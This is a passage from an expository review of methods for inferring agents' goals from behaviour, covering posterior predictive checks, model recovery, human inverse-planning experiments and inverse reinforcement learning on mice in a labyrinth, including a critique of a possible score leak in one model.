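| Turning whenever it faces a wall | −20.1 | −45.6 | 0.00 |
| 100 random steps | −141.6 | −144.1 | 0.08 |

A simple reactive rule describes the triangle that turns at walls much better than any of the four goals does. An observer might think the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals, so the result doesn't show whether the rule describes the triangle better than that goal would.

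The posterior for "agent" can be 1.00 even if no goal forecasts well. On the roundabout path, the agent mixture gave the triangle's moves a geometric mean probability of about 0.34, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four directions. The posterior is near 1 because the device mixture did worse. On the random path, the posterior for "device" is 0.92, but guessing, with a log probability of −138.6, predicts the moves better than either mixture.

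The posterior for "agent" also sums the support for all the goals. Orseau and colleagues tested a path on which the triangle changed its destination partway. For a while, the mixture did not identify which balloon the triangle was after, even though the path as a whole was far more probable for an agent than for a device. The higher probability for an agent depended on allowing agents to switch goals. The path's log probability was −30.3 for agents that could switch, −64.5 for devices, and −92.1 for agents with a single fixed goal.

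MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness comes closer to testing one particular goal. But a system can score well on it and still behave in ways that its attributed goal would hardly ever produce.

### Whether any attribution fits

A *posterior predictive check* looks for such behavior. The investigator draws a reward from the posterior, simulates an agent with that reward in the same situations, and repeats this many times. The simulated data sets come from the distribution

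P(D_rep | D) = Σ P(R | D) P(D_rep | R)

The investigator also chooses a statistic T, a number that summarizes some aspect of the behavior, and calculates how often the simulations produce a value at least as large as the real one:

P(T(D_rep) ≥ T(D) | D)

A value very close to 0 or 1 means that the real behavior would be surprising if the attribution were true.

The recalibrated charger goal implies that the robot goes to the charger 70 percent of the time, whichever side the charger is on. The real robot did so 90 percent of the time when the charger was on the right and 50 percent when it was on the left, a gap of 0.4. In simulations with 50 rooms of each kind, the gap averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(0.21/50 + 0.21/50), or 0.092. The observed gap is 4.4 standard deviations from zero, so the attribution doesn't fit. The average log score of −0.611 already showed room for improvement,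 but the direction of the gap shows that the attribution is missing a bias toward the right.

A check can only find problems that affect its statistic. If the robot has a habit of turning right 70 percent of the time, it should reach the charger in 70 percent of the rooms where the charger is on the right and 30 percent of those where it is on the left. The gap is exactly 0.4, so the habit passes this check. But the habit also implies that the robot reaches the charger in half of all rooms, and the actual share of 70 percent is again 4.4 standard deviations from the prediction.

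The attribution with both tendencies passes both checks because the investigator fitted it to these two frequencies, but it might still fail others. Suppose that, in the rooms with the charger on the left, the robot went left in the first 25 and right in the last 25. It would have changed direction once, while the simulations would average 24.5 changes with a standard deviation of 3.5. The marginal likelihood and the leave-one-out score wouldn't detect this because, for these attributions, neither depends on the order of the rooms.

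For systems that move around, several statistics are useful:

- *Revisits* count how often the system returns to a place it has already left. A Boltzmann policy has no memory and tends to backtrack, so too many simulated revisits suggest that the real system remembers where it has been.
- *Path length* divided by the shortest possible length shows whether the system's detours are as long as the planner implies. If the real detours all pass through the same spot, something there may be rewarding.
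- *Dwell time* is how long the system stays in each place. Long stays at a supposedly worthless spot also suggest a missing reward.
- *Recovery after a blocked route* is the number of steps before the system commits to the best detour. A slow recovery may mean that it follows a habit or doesn't know about the block.

Statistics for whole runs can expose problems that don't show up in scores for single steps. Suppose a mouse walks straight ahead for all 20 steps in nine runs out of ten, and walks backward throughout the tenth. A forecast that gives each forward step an independent probability of 0.9 exactly matches the average share of forward steps. But only 12 percent of runs simulated from that forecast have no backward step, compared with 90 percent of the real ones.

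Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, regard checking whether a model fits the data as its real test, because posterior probabilities only divide belief among the models someone has thought of. If all of those models are false, which they take to be normal in social science, more data concentrates the posterior on the closest approximations, but these may still be badly wrong about what the researcher wants to know.

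In one of Gelman and Shalizi's examples, Gelman and other researchers began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every American state. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, so they let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states like Mississippi than in rich ones like Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. Gelman and Shalizi also prefer to combine rival models in a larger one instead of choosing between them, much as the attribution with both tendencies combines the charger goal and the habit.

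They also caution that passing a check is good evidence only if the attribution would probably have failed had it been wrong, and that enough data will reject any simple model. In 160,000 rooms, a gap of 0.01 would also be 4.4 standard deviations, though few people would care about a bias that small. The investigator should therefore report the size of a discrepancy as well as how surprising it is.

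### Recovering known answers first

An investigator can test a comparison method on simulated agents with known goals before trusting its results on real data. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend two such checks. In *parameter recovery*, the investigator simulates data from a model with known settings, fits the same model to that data, and compares the estimated settings with the true ones. In *model recovery*, the investigator simulates data from every candidate model and counts how often the comparison identifies the model that generated the data.

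For the robot, parameter recovery would give estimates of each reward that scatter around 1.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.27. Model recovery would fail completely in the original training rooms because the charger goal and the habit predict the same behavior there.

Wilson and Collins simulated data from five models of how people choose between two slot machines, then checked whether model comparison identified the model that had generated the data. When the simulated choices were fairly noisy, the comparison was always correct for data from a model that chose at random, but only 30 percent of the time for data from the most complex model. For someone with real data, it is more useful to know how likely it is that the best-fitting model generated the data. That probability was 97 percent when the most complex model fit best but only 54 percent when the random model did, because noisy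 data from the other models often looked random too. With less noise, the models were much easier to tell apart, so the simulations should use parameter values close to those that fit the real data.

Leaving a minor tendency out of a model can distort the estimate of a major one. When Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a preference for one side, a model without that preference gave poor estimates of how fast they learned and how consistently they chose. Adding the preference made the estimates much more accurate. Likewise, an investigator who ignores the robot's bias toward the right would estimate the charger's reward at 0.85 instead of 1.1.

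Such checks are now common in psychology. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, the researchers simulated 120 data sets from each of two models and identified the right model for 104 of the first 120 and 101 of the second. Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, simulated 200 agents that were penalized for moving in a different direction from their neighbors. Their method recovered the known penalties, with more uncertainty about situations that the agents rarely entered. They then applied it to real guppies and inferred that the fish valued moving together more than heading for shelter. Recovery from simulated data is a best case, because the simulated agents follow one of the candidate models exactly and real guppies probably don't.

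### Letting the model run on its own

Stefano Palminteri, Valentin Wyart and Etienne Koechlin, who study human decision-making, argue that researchers should simulate fitted models so that the models can be falsified. In their example, which Wilson and Collins retell, a simulated learner chooses between options, and the good option sometimes becomes the bad one. One model of the learner repeats recent choices. Another repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure. The repeating model predicts the learner's next choice better, but it ignores rewards, so when it runs on its own it can't reproduce the learner's switch to the new good option.

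The repeating model predicts well because each forecast uses the learner's actual past choices, so its forecasts change once the learner has switched. A forecast of a mouse's next step can benefit in the same way from the steps the mouse has just taken, which is a reason to check whether a simulated mouse ever reaches the cheese without that information. Palminteri and colleagues would reject the repeating model despite its better score. Wilson and Collins add that the better score still means the other model must be missing something important.

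When run on its own, a fitted model can also perform a task better than the agent it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins simulated a learner that ignored the signals indicating which of three actions would be rewarded, and fitted a model that used those signals. The model predicted this learner's choices better than those of a learner that did use the signals, because the second learner was noisier. But when they ran the model with the settings fitted to the first learner, it learned the task far better than that learner had.

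### Using the data twice

The charger check used the same 100 rooms to set the probability at 0.7 and to judge the simulations based on it, so it cannot detect some failures. For example, the simulated robots will reach the charger in about 70 percent of all rooms because the investigator chose the probability to match that figure. If the real robot had reached it in 60 percent, the simulations would have matched that instead. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that statisticians dispute whether posterior predictive checks have enough power to be useful. They also list agreement with data not used in the fitting as something to check.

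A held-out check avoids the problem by fitting the attribution to the training data and comparing its simulations with the test data:

P(T(D_rep) ≥ T(D_test) | D_train)

The original forecast, a 0.9 probability that the robot goes to the charger, came from the training rooms. In simulations of the new rooms based on this forecast, the robot goes to the charger 90 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The robot actually went there 70 percent of the time, which is 6.7 standard deviations lower. This check detects overconfidence that refitting the forecast to the new rooms would hide.

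Fitting the goal to some of the observations leaves fewer for the check. If the investigator fitted the charger goal to half of the new rooms and found the same gap of 0.4 in the other half, the gap would be 3.1 standard deviations instead of 4.4.

Choosing a statistic after looking at the data is another way of using the data twice. If an investigator tries twenty independent statistics, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking odd under a correct attribution, the chance that at least one looks odd is 64 percent. It is safer to look for odd patterns in the training runs, write down statistics that would reveal them, and calculate them on the held-out runs. If the attribution fails and the investigator revises it, testing the revision requires new runs.

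## Inverse planning experiments in cognitive science

Infants aged six to twelve months seem to predict behavior from goals. The psychologists Gergely and Csibra and their colleagues repeatedly showed infants a colored circle jumping over an obstacle to reach another object, then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it went straight to the object, which suggests that they expected the shorter route. Infants who had instead seen the same jumps with nothing in the circle's way looked equally long at both routes.

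In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed that observers form such expectations by inverse planning. In their model, the observer assumes the agent follows a Boltzmann policy and predicts a new path by averaging over the possible goals.

To test this, the researchers told sixteen adults that a cartoon mouse took a more or less direct route to a piece of cheese, then showed them the mouse running there from four different starting points. In one version, though, the mouse always ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box before turning toward the cheese. After one such path, the adults still expected a direct route from a new starting point. With each further path, they grew more confident that the mouse would go through the spot, and the model also assigned that route a higher probability.

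The procedure resembles a prediction test with a new starting state, but the mouse was not real and never ran the last path, so the researchers compared the model's forecasts with the adults' forecasts.

### Four models of what observers assume

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, ran three larger experiments with small circles moving through mazes. They introduced the circles as intelligent aliens and compared four models of how observers might infer an alien's goal:

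- The *fixed-goal model* allows one destination for the whole path, so it can explain a detour only as noise.
- The *changing-goal model* allows the agent to switch to another destination after any step, with a fixed probability.
- The *subgoal model* allows the agent to make one stop on the way to its final destination.
- The *last-movement heuristic* ignores everything except the latest step, and takes the goal to be whatever the agent has just moved toward.

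In all three experiments, the researchers measured how closely each model's answers correlated with the observers' average answers. The table gives the cross-validated correlations.

| Model | Experiment 1: where is it going now? | Experiment 2: where was it going earlier? | Experiment 3: which route from a new start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
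| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1, sixteen people watched 99 clips that paused partway along a path, and rated how likely the agent was to be heading for each of three marked goals. The heuristic did almost as well as the changing-goal model because most of the paths pointed clearly to one goal.

The two differed mainly in mazes where the wall had a gap. An agent heading for goal B could go straight through the gap, but some agents went around the wall. Just past the wall, their latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well, but observers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an agent that wanted B would have used the gap. The heuristic rated the two goals about equally. If the agent then turned toward B, observers quickly changed their minds, while the fixed-goal model still rated A more likely.

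In Experiment 2, another sixteen people saw the whole path and judged which goal the agent had in mind at an earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because they assign one final goal to the whole path, so they give the same answer for every point on it.

### Predicting a route from a new start

In Experiment 3, 23 people watched an agent travel to a marked goal up to four times, usually starting from a different square each time. After each path, they saw two possible routes from a new starting square and rated which one the agent was more likely to take. One route was direct, and the other detoured through a square where the agent might have a subgoal.

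The researchers varied whether the earlier paths were direct, whether a wall stood in the way, and how large a detour the suspected subgoal required. Observers came to expect the indirect route when the agent had repeatedly made unnecessary detours through the same square, especially when the detours were large. They didn't expect it when the agent had passed through that square only to get around a wall, or when its paths were direct and shared no such square.

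The subgoal model reproduced all of these effects. Its correlation with the observers' ratings was 0.96 in cross-validation and 0.97 with its best-fitting parameters. A model that can add a stop anywhere could explain almost any path, but Bayes' rule, like the marginal likelihood, penalizes this flexibility because each particular stop starts with a low probability. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 50 to 1 against a stop at one square, and each detour through that square is five times as probable if the agent means to go there. After one such detour, the odds are 10 to 1 against the stop. After four, they are 12.5 to 1 in favor.

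The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route, even after four detours through the same square, because every detour counts as a mistake in the model. Its predictions therefore don't match the changes in observers' ratings as evidence accumulates, and the correlation between the two is close to zero.

The changing-goal model is too flexible. It can explain a detour by assuming that the agent first wanted to reach the middle square and then changed its mind. But this implies only that the agent may change its mind again on the next path, at any point and to any destination. When the researchers extended the model to predict routes from a new starting point, it predicted erratic movement and reached a correlation of only 0.54.

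The same model had best described paths in progress. Anyone attributing goals to a real system could make a similar mistake by assigning a new goal to every turn, which fits the recorded behavior closely but does little to help predict what the system will do from a different starting point.

### What the correlations measure

These scores measure how well a model matches observers' judgments of cartoon agents, so they support a theory of how people attribute goals but don't show that the attributions are accurate. The researchers drew the agents' paths, so there was no independent agent whose behavior could prove the observers wrong. If all the observers had made the same mistake, the best-scoring model would have made it too.

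The fitted values depend on the observers as well as the agents. The changing-goal model fitted best with a beta of 2 in Experiment 1 and 0.5 in Experiment 2, which implies a much noisier agent in the second, even though the agents followed the same paths in both. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task may have been harder, or that the instructions made a difference, because they told the second group that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go.

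A model's probabilities can correlate highly with observers' probabilities without matching them. Suppose observers put the probability of the indirect route at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in three conditions, and a model puts it at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, although the model is far more confident than the observers in two of the three conditions, a difference that a log score would reflect.

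Baker and colleagues also calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths that observers saw in each experiment. In Experiment 3, the subgoal model had a higher log marginal likelihood (−236.5) than the changing-goal model (−294.3). The changing-goal model had the highest likelihood in the other two experiments. In every experiment, the model that best described the paths also best matched the observers' judgments. This suggests that people attribute a kind of goal that suits the behavior they see. But the researchers had designed the Experiment 3 paths to suggest subgoals, so it is unsurprising that a model with subgoals described them well.

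### Inferring preferences from a single choice

Moving agents give observers a lot of evidence, because every step is a choice. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, studied what people infer from a single choice. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing some bags of candy and the bag that a hypothetical person had chosen, which always contained candy X. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a preference for X. For about half the students, the cards showed sets of electric shocks instead, and they judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

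The model adds up the values of the items in each option, assumes a Boltzmann policy, and infers the values by Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, each candy is worth either 1 or 2, and candy X has a 40 percent chance of being worth 2. If someone picks X over candy A, that chance rises to 51 percent. If they pick X over both A and B, it rises to 56 percent. If every option includes X, it stays at 40 percent, because the person would have received X whatever they chose.

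For candies, the model's ordering had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ordering. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90 when the model ranked the cards by the expected value of X and 0.93 when it ranked them by the probability that X was the most tolerable shock.

Jern and colleagues also tested parts of the calculation separately. A model based only on how probable the choice would be if X were the person's favorite had a correlation of −0.51 for candies. A person whose favorite is X is less likely to pick it from three candies than from two, because there are more ways to pick something else, so under this model the choice among three is weaker evidence. A model based only on how surprising the choice was had a correlation of 0.74. Under this model, picking one bag out of four is informative even when all four contain X.

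In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp tested whether the students might have been using simple cues, such as the number of candies the person turned down. They listed ten such cues and looked for the smallest set that matched each student's ordering as well as the full model did. Matching most students' orderings took at least four cues. For 14 of the 41 students in the candy analysis, even a weighted combination of all ten did not match as well as the full model.

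The averages hide some disagreement about shocks. When the researchers grouped students with similar orderings, they found eight who seemed to rank cards by the expected value of X and twelve who seemed to rank them by the probability that X was the most tolerable. Simple cues better explained the orderings of another nine, and ten students fit no group. A model can therefore closely match the average ordering without describing how each person reached it, just as a pooled reward can describe a group of mice without describing any one of them.

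### Agents whose plans fail

People can often tell what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. Inferring the goal of a failed attempt is difficult for a model that assumes the agent knows the best route and only occasionally makes a mistake. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* studies this problem in mazes with locked doors, keys and three gems. Each key works only once, so an agent that wants the blue gem might use its first key on the nearest door and then find it can't open the next one.

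The model in this paper assumes that agents plan a limited, variable distance ahead, follow that partial plan, and then plan again. It tracks many combinations of a goal and a partial plan, and updates their weights as the agent moves. The model can therefore still attribute the goal of getting the blue gem to an agent that gets stuck.

Eight people watched ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. The limited-planning model's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann policy. On one path, the agent collected a key and then turned back for another, which showed that it was after the blue gem. The Boltzmann model continued to favor the yellow gem because it treated turning back as a fairly likely mistake.

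In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) later applied a similar planner to written stories about a contestant looking for trophies behind locked doors. A language model turned each story into a planning problem. The combined system was again tested against people's judgments, and it predicted readers' judgments of the contestant's goal better than a language model alone.

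The gem study also compared the models' answers with the true goals of simulated agents, some of which planned optimally while others had the limited foresight that the new model assumes. A quarter of the way along the path, the limited-planning model identified the right gem 74 percent of the time and the Boltzmann version 44 percent. Three quarters of the way along, the limited-planning model was still at 74 percent, while the Boltzmann version had reached 80 percent.

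The Boltzmann version had some advantage because the researchers gave it the recorded paths in advance to compute its policies. Participants also judged different paths from the ones used to measure accuracy. Even so, the model that agreed much less with people was slightly better at identifying the true goal late in the path, so agreement with human judgment can't replace a measure of accuracy.

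The researchers then collected 30 paths from each of five people. When three quarters of a path was complete, the limited-planning model identified the right gem in 79 percent of cases. In another task, it identified which of five words a person was spelling with blocks in 73 percent of cases. These are recovery tests, but they involve real actors. Five people is a very small sample, however.

### Predicting actions with short programs

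Someone who waits for a green light and then crosses the road may be following a routine, and an observer can predict the crossing without knowing where the person is going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method based on this idea. ROTE prompts a language model with a record of an agent's behavior to write many short Python programs that could have produced it. It then averages the programs' predictions for the next action, giving more weight to shorter programs and to those that reproduce the record well.

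Each program names a single action, so ROTE reserves a little probability for the others, much as an epsilon-greedy planner does.

Jha and colleagues scored their method, ROTE, on how well it predicted actions. They wrote ten programs for agents in a small grid with colored blocks, ranging from patrolling the grid to finding all the green blocks. Ten people then acted out the same routines without seeing the code. To compare ROTE with human predictors, the researchers had another 25 people watch the first 20 steps of a recording and predict the next five.

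The main goal-based method compared with ROTE was AutoToM, which has a language model propose goals and beliefs and weighs them by inverse planning. ROTE predicted people's actions significantly better than AutoToM, both one step ahead and over several steps, and was about as accurate overall as human predictors. The human predictors were much better at predicting some routines, including patrolling clockwise and moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

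After watching a scripted agent for 20 steps, ROTE used the same programs and weights to predict the agent's next ten actions in a different environment. It was less accurate than in the original environment but still beat all the other automated methods. In a household simulator where language models controlled the agents, ROTE was the best at predicting which of 19 tools an agent would use next. Its largest advantage over other methods was about 50 percent.

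This is a predictive success, but it is limited evidence about whether goals are useful. The people were acting out routines that the researchers had chosen, which should suit a method that looks for routines. AutoToM may also have failed because its language model proposed poor goals or because its planner was wrong. Some of the programs also contain goals. The agent that looks for green blocks computes a route to them, so a program that predicts it well may have to compute one too.

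Repetition probably also explains part of the result. Jha and colleagues found a correlation of 0.303 between ROTE's accuracy and how often an agent returned to an earlier state. They call this extremely low, but it is large enough to matter. A more direct test of goals would give both methods the correct goal, such as "all pink blocks in the corner", and check whether knowing the goal improves the forecast of a program that describes only the routine. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit the household tasks better than rigid scripts, because forcing the programs into a strict sequence of states made ROTE's predictions there significantly worse.

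### Simulated walkers with known beliefs

Observers also attribute beliefs, which are harder to check than goals because a person's destination eventually becomes obvious and their beliefs may not. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating the people. The simulated walkers choose among 24 destinations of six kinds, such as places to eat or attend class. Each walker has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five destinations are closed. It picks a kind of activity, then a matching destination it believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest route there.

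A neural network receives a walker's earlier trips and the beginning of a new one. It estimates the walker's preferences and beliefs, then combines these estimates with the current route to predict the destination. The researchers compared it with an inverse planner that was given the rules by which the walkers moved and estimated their preferences from past visits.

Halfway along the route, the network predicted the correct destination 36.3 percent of the time and the inverse planner 34.8 percent, compared with about 4 percent for random guessing. With the whole route visible, the inverse planner reached 93.1 percent and the network 55.6 percent. The walkers take nearly shortest routes, and a planner that uses this fact can by then rule out almost every other destination. The network was about as accurate on new walkers, at 36.1 percent halfway and 56.9 percent at the end.

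The network's estimates of beliefs were much weaker. It classified 76.1 percent of them correctly, but assuming that every walker believes every destination is open would be right at least 79 percent of the time, since at most five of the 24 beliefs are false. That assumption would miss every false belief, while the network found some of them. Its F1 score for false beliefs, which is high only if the network finds most of them and raises few false alarms, was 33.3 percent.

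Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network without the part that estimates beliefs, and it predicted destinations about as well. Accurate predictions of where these walkers go are therefore little evidence that the full network estimates their beliefs correctly. The belief estimates are more useful for predicting what a walker would do if its beliefs changed. When the researchers edited the estimate to indicate that a walker believed its destination was closed, the predicted probability of it going there fell.

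Doering and colleagues could run these checks because they knew the walkers' true beliefs and preferences, but relying on that knowledge also limits what the checks show. They gave the walkers exactly the kinds of beliefs and preferences that the network estimates, and used the true values to train it. The new walkers came from the same simulator. The researchers acknowledge that they can confirm the estimates because they have the true values, and they don't claim that behavior alone would be enough to identify beliefs and preferences.

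A simulated walker's preferences can't change, so if it stops visiting a favorite café, a natural explanation is that it believes the café is closed. A real pedestrian who stops going might also believe that, or might have stopped liking coffee.

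## Forecasts of mice, drivers and walkers

A taxi driver's choice of route to a fixed destination shows how the driver weighs speed against road type and awkward turns. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred such preferences from location records of taxis in Pittsburgh and used them to predict the routes of held-out trips, given each trip's start and destination. They scored the model by how much of the predicted route the driver took and by the probability it gave to the driver's actual route. The model did better than assuming that drivers take the fastest route, and better than a Boltzmann model that chooses one turn at a time.

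Both models infer a reward, so the comparison with the Boltzmann model tests the planner. Suppose three routes to an office are equally good. One leaves home to the north, and the other two leave to the south and divide later. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn gives the northern route a half and each southern route a quarter. Ziebart and colleagues instead assign probabilities to whole routes, so each route gets a third, as it would with soft values. If drivers use all three equally, the average log score is −1.10 for the whole-route model and −1.16 for the turn-by-turn model.

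In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied people walking through a virtual room with a path to follow, targets to collect and obstacles to avoid. Planning for every arrangement of objects would be impractical, so their model solves a small problem for each object and adds up the action values. Each kind of object has its own reward and its own discount factor, which determines how near it must be to affect the walker. The model predicted people's movements under different instructions, and simulated walkers that used it reproduced human paths in new environments. Predicting paths in new environments is a demanding test, though a forecast that assumes constant velocity would be an important baseline.

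### Ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, gave each mouse seven hours of free access to a dark maze. Its corridors branch like a tree, with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes in total. A port at one dead end dispensed a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. Several research groups have since tested their models on the same mice.

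All ten thirsty mice found the water port within 2,000 seconds, and after about ten drinks they usually took the shortest route to it from the entrance. "Wants water" predicts those trips well. But the mice spent 84 percent of their time in the maze exploring, meaning they weren't on a direct path to the water or the exit. To predict what they did in that time, a forecaster therefore needs either to attribute more goals to them or to use a method that doesn't rely on goals.

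Rosenberg and colleagues tried the second option. They fitted lookup tables to 80 percent of each mouse's record, predicting its next move from the last few nodes it visited, and tested them on the rest. They scored only moves at junctions during exploration. For the thirsty mice, the best tables left 1.22 bits of uncertainty per move, compared with 1.58 for guessing evenly among the three possible moves. In the natural-log scores used here, these are −0.84 and −1.10.

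These figures help in judging the later models, which have four possible actions and so are often compared with a chance score of ln(1/4), or −1.39. That baseline is too easy to beat, because a junction allows only three moves and a mouse at a dead end can only turn back. If a mouse turned at random, about a quarter of its moves would start at dead ends, so a forecaster who knew only the layout would score three quarters of −1.10, or −0.82.

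### Fading goals and switching goals

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, represent a mouse's goals as maps that give each node a reward. The reward at any moment is a weighted sum of the maps:

r_t(s) = Σ α_k,t u_k(s)

Here u_k is map k and α_k,t is its weight at time t. The method favors weights that change gradually, as thirst or fatigue might. For the thirsty mice, it found a water map and a home map. The water port was the most rewarding node at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds.

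Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 160 trips and held out 40. The weights depend only on the time since the trip began, so a forecast for second eight of a held-out trip uses the weights for second eight of the training trips. This avoids using the held-out actions, but it works only if the trips are alike. To ensure this, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trips before splitting them.

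Their model predicted the held-out trips much better than random guessing and two methods with a fixed reward. A lookup table of what mice usually do at each node and second would have been a harder baseline to beat, because it could also represent a habit of going to the port and then home. The researchers chose the number of maps and other settings by how well the model scored on the held-out trips, so those scores are probably a little too high.

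Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that a mouse has one goal at a time and switches abruptly between goals, with a probability that depends only on the current goal. Their method predicted the mice better than Ashwood and colleagues' model did on the same 200 trips, again with a fifth held out. They settled on two goals, "thirsty" and "tired", using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

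Zhu and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that animals' goals change in steps. It may be, but the two models also differ in other ways. Ashwood and colleagues assign rewards to nodes. Zhu and colleagues assign one to every action at every node, so their model can reproduce any set of turning frequencies. In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' method predicted better even when both methods were limited to a single goal. They attribute that advantage to how they solve for the reward, and the same advantage could explain part of the result with real mice.

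Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let both the switches and the rewards depend on where the mouse is and has been. Their model, SWIRL, can represent a mouse that wants to reach the port and then to leave because no more water is coming. They cut the mice's records into 238 sequences of 500 moves instead of selecting similar trips, then fitted the model to 80 percent of the sequences and tested it on the rest.

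The version with both kinds of memory scored higher than versions with one or neither. It found goals that the researchers call water, home and explore. In explore mode, a mouse already at the port got 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere got 0.7. Extending the memory to three or four nodes improved the score further. Rosenberg and colleagues' best lookup tables also used about four nodes of history, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better goals and how much from a better record of the mouse's habits.

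In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) model mouse behavior, including maze navigation, by building each policy from shared components. Several components can be active at once.

### When the forecast already contains the action

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, report the highest score so far on the 238 sequences. Their model, PRISM, has several goals, each with its own Boltzmann policy, and a recurrent network, the *gate*, that weights the goals at every step. The gate carries a summary of the sequence from one step to the next, so nobody has to decide in advance how much history matters. With three goals, PRISM scored −0.65 on held-out sequences, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL.

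The next table compares these scores with those of the forecasts that use no goals. The two ranges are rough conversions of Rosenberg and colleagues' setting to all moves, based on the assumption that between a fifth and a quarter of the moves started at dead ends.

| Forecast | Log score per move |
|---|---|
| Even guess among four actions | −1.39 |
| Even guess among the moves the maze allows | −0.88 to −0.82 |
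| PRISM with one goal | −0.87 |
| SWIRL with three goals | −0.73 |
| PRISM with three goals | −0.65 |
| Lookup table of recent nodes, no goals | −0.67 to −0.63 |

PRISM with one goal predicts the mice's moves hardly better than the labyrinth's layout alone. The lookup table seems to do about as well as PRISM with three goals. The comparison isn't exact, because Rosenberg and colleagues fitted each mouse separately and left out direct trips to the water and the exit, which they could identify only by seeing where the mouse went. Still, the labyrinth scores don't yet show that attributing goals to the mice predicts their moves better than a good record of their habits.

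PRISM's own score may also be too high. Sheng and colleagues write that, in the labyrinth, the gate's input at each step consists of the mouse's current node and its current action. That action is the one the model is supposed to predict. If the test score uses the gate's weights from the same step, it is

log Σ g_k(s_t, a_t) π_k(a_t | s_t)

where g_k is the weight on goal k and π_k is the policy for that goal. The weights also depend on earlier steps, which the formula leaves out for brevity.

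A gate that receives the outcome before setting its weights can score perfectly on events that nobody can predict. Suppose a model attributes two goals to a fair coin, one under which it always lands heads and one under which it always lands tails. If the gate has to set its weights before the flip, it can do no better than one half each, so the forecast scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it receives the result first, it can put all its weight on the goal that matches, and the formula gives every flip a probability of 1 and a score of 0. Even if each goal produced its preferred side only 90 percent of the time, the score would be −0.11.

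Held-out data don't prevent this, because the gate receives the held-out actions too. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible actions reveals the leak. For a coin toss, the probabilities of heads and tails should sum to 1. With the leaking gate, the formula gives heads a probability of 1 if the coin lands heads and tails a probability of 1 if it lands tails, so the sum is 2.

In general, the sum can be as large as the number of goals or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. Adding goals therefore gives a leaking gate more room to inflate the score. Sheng and colleagues' scores do rise with every added goal, both for the mice and for recordings of a robot arm under human control, whose movements they sorted into 32 actions:

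| Number of goals | Mice in the labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

A steady rise doesn't prove a leak, since mice may really have six goals. But a small leak would change the ranking. PRISM's advantage over SWIRL is 0.08 per move, and it would vanish if the probabilities of the possible actions typically summed to 1.08 instead of 1.

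This concern rests on a reading of the paper's description, because Sheng and colleagues give no formula for the test score, and their code might use the gate's weights from the step before. Some of their results also suggest that any leak in the labyrinth is limited. They penalized rapid changes in the weights there, which makes it harder for the gate to follow each action, though they used no such penalty for the robot arm. When they replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer, another kind of neural network, three goals scored −0.87, the same as one, so a gate doesn't necessarily exploit the action. They also tried a variant that predicts the current goal from the previous step's goal and observation, and they describe its score as comparable but give no figures.

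SWIRL's score doesn't have this problem. It scores each move using the probability of each goal, calculated from the mouse's earlier moves and locations, and updates those probabilities only after scoring the move. For the fair coin, this procedure could not score above −0.69 on average.

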